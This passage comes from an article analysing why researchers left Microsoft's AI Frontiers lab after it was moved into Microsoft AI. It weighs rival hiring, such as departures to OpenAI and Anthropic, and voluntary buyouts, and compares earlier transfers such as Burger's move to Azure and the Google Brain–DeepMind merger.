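Researchers could also have left because other employers were competing for them, even if nothing had changed at Microsoft Research. If so, people should have been leaving before September, including from parts of Microsoft that were doing well, and many should have gone to competitors.

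In October 2024, Sébastien Bubeck, one of Microsoft's AI vice presidents, left for OpenAI. He had been central to Microsoft's small language models, according to *A major Microsoft AI researcher is joining OpenAI* (2024). Microsoft said that he was leaving to continue his work on artificial general intelligence and that it looked forward to working with him through OpenAI. Microsoft still relied on OpenAI for its main models then, so it could expect to benefit from his work there. A similar loss would probably hurt Microsoft more now that it is trying to build its own main models.

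Eric Boyd left more recently. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that he had joined Anthropic as head of infrastructure after 17 years at Microsoft. He had been president of its AI platform, overseeing more than 1,500 people and the computing that served OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft's customers. In June he wrote that he had been using Anthropic's Fable 5 model for two months, so he must have joined by about April.

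Boyd is a useful comparison because he was an executive in the cloud business, not a researcher at Microsoft Research. His part of the company was central to Microsoft's AI plans and, as far as is known, nobody had moved it against its staff's wishes, but he still left. He praised Anthropic for its leading models and culture. Haranas put Anthropic's value at nearly $1 trillion, with a stock market listing planned, so it could presumably also offer attractive shares.

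Hiring by rivals explains the timing of departures from AI Frontiers less well. Langford left within about two months of the transfer, although someone of his standing could probably have had good offers for years. It is more likely that rival hiring and the transfer worked together. A researcher who could easily find a job elsewhere may stay out of loyalty or habit until a reorganisation gives them a reason to look.

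Microsoft could still attract people who build models. Microsoft AI had just recruited well-known researchers from the Allen Institute for AI. Their placement in Microsoft AI is some evidence that the company now wanted such work done there.

Some researchers may have left because Microsoft offered them a buyout. *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the offer on 26 October. Going by the July figures for the job cuts, 60,000 employees was about a quarter of the workforce. The offer came too late to explain anyone's decision in September, and Langford doesn't mention it. But it makes departures from late October onwards harder to interpret, because a researcher who accepted a buyout may have had no quarrel with Microsoft AI.

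### How have other transfers turned out?

Microsoft had moved a research team into a product organisation before, with a much better result. In 2018 Burger took his team from Microsoft Research into Azure, the company's cloud business, where they helped found a division that designs custom hardware. There he and members of his team developed microscaling, a compact way to store the numbers in an AI model. A block of numbers shares one scaling factor, so each number needs only 4, 6 or 8 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. Microsoft says microscaling formats are now widely used and contribute to the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2023 Burger returned to Microsoft Research to run the core labs.

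Burger's team had two big advantages over AI Frontiers. It had spent years working on hardware for Microsoft's data centres, so Azure already had a use for its skills. It also helped found its new division, while AI Frontiers joined a much larger organisation that already had leaders, methods and a schedule.

Google's merger of two AI labs is a closer comparison because it also involved AI research. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took the Google Brain team out of Google Research and combined it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The new organisation was meant to build Google's most capable models, and it released the first version of Gemini that December. Gemini has since become one of the leading families of models. The rest of Google Research continued separately, much as most of Microsoft Research has.

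The comparison is limited, because DeepMind was itself a research lab and Brain was far larger than AI Frontiers. But Google also put researchers in charge of the merged organisation. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis ran it, and Brain co-founder Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, so people from both sides could influence which ideas went into the next model. Kamar kept her title when AI Frontiers moved, but Microsoft does not seem to have given her or anyone else from the lab a comparable say over Microsoft AI's models. If it had, Langford might at least have had someone senior to take his ideas to.
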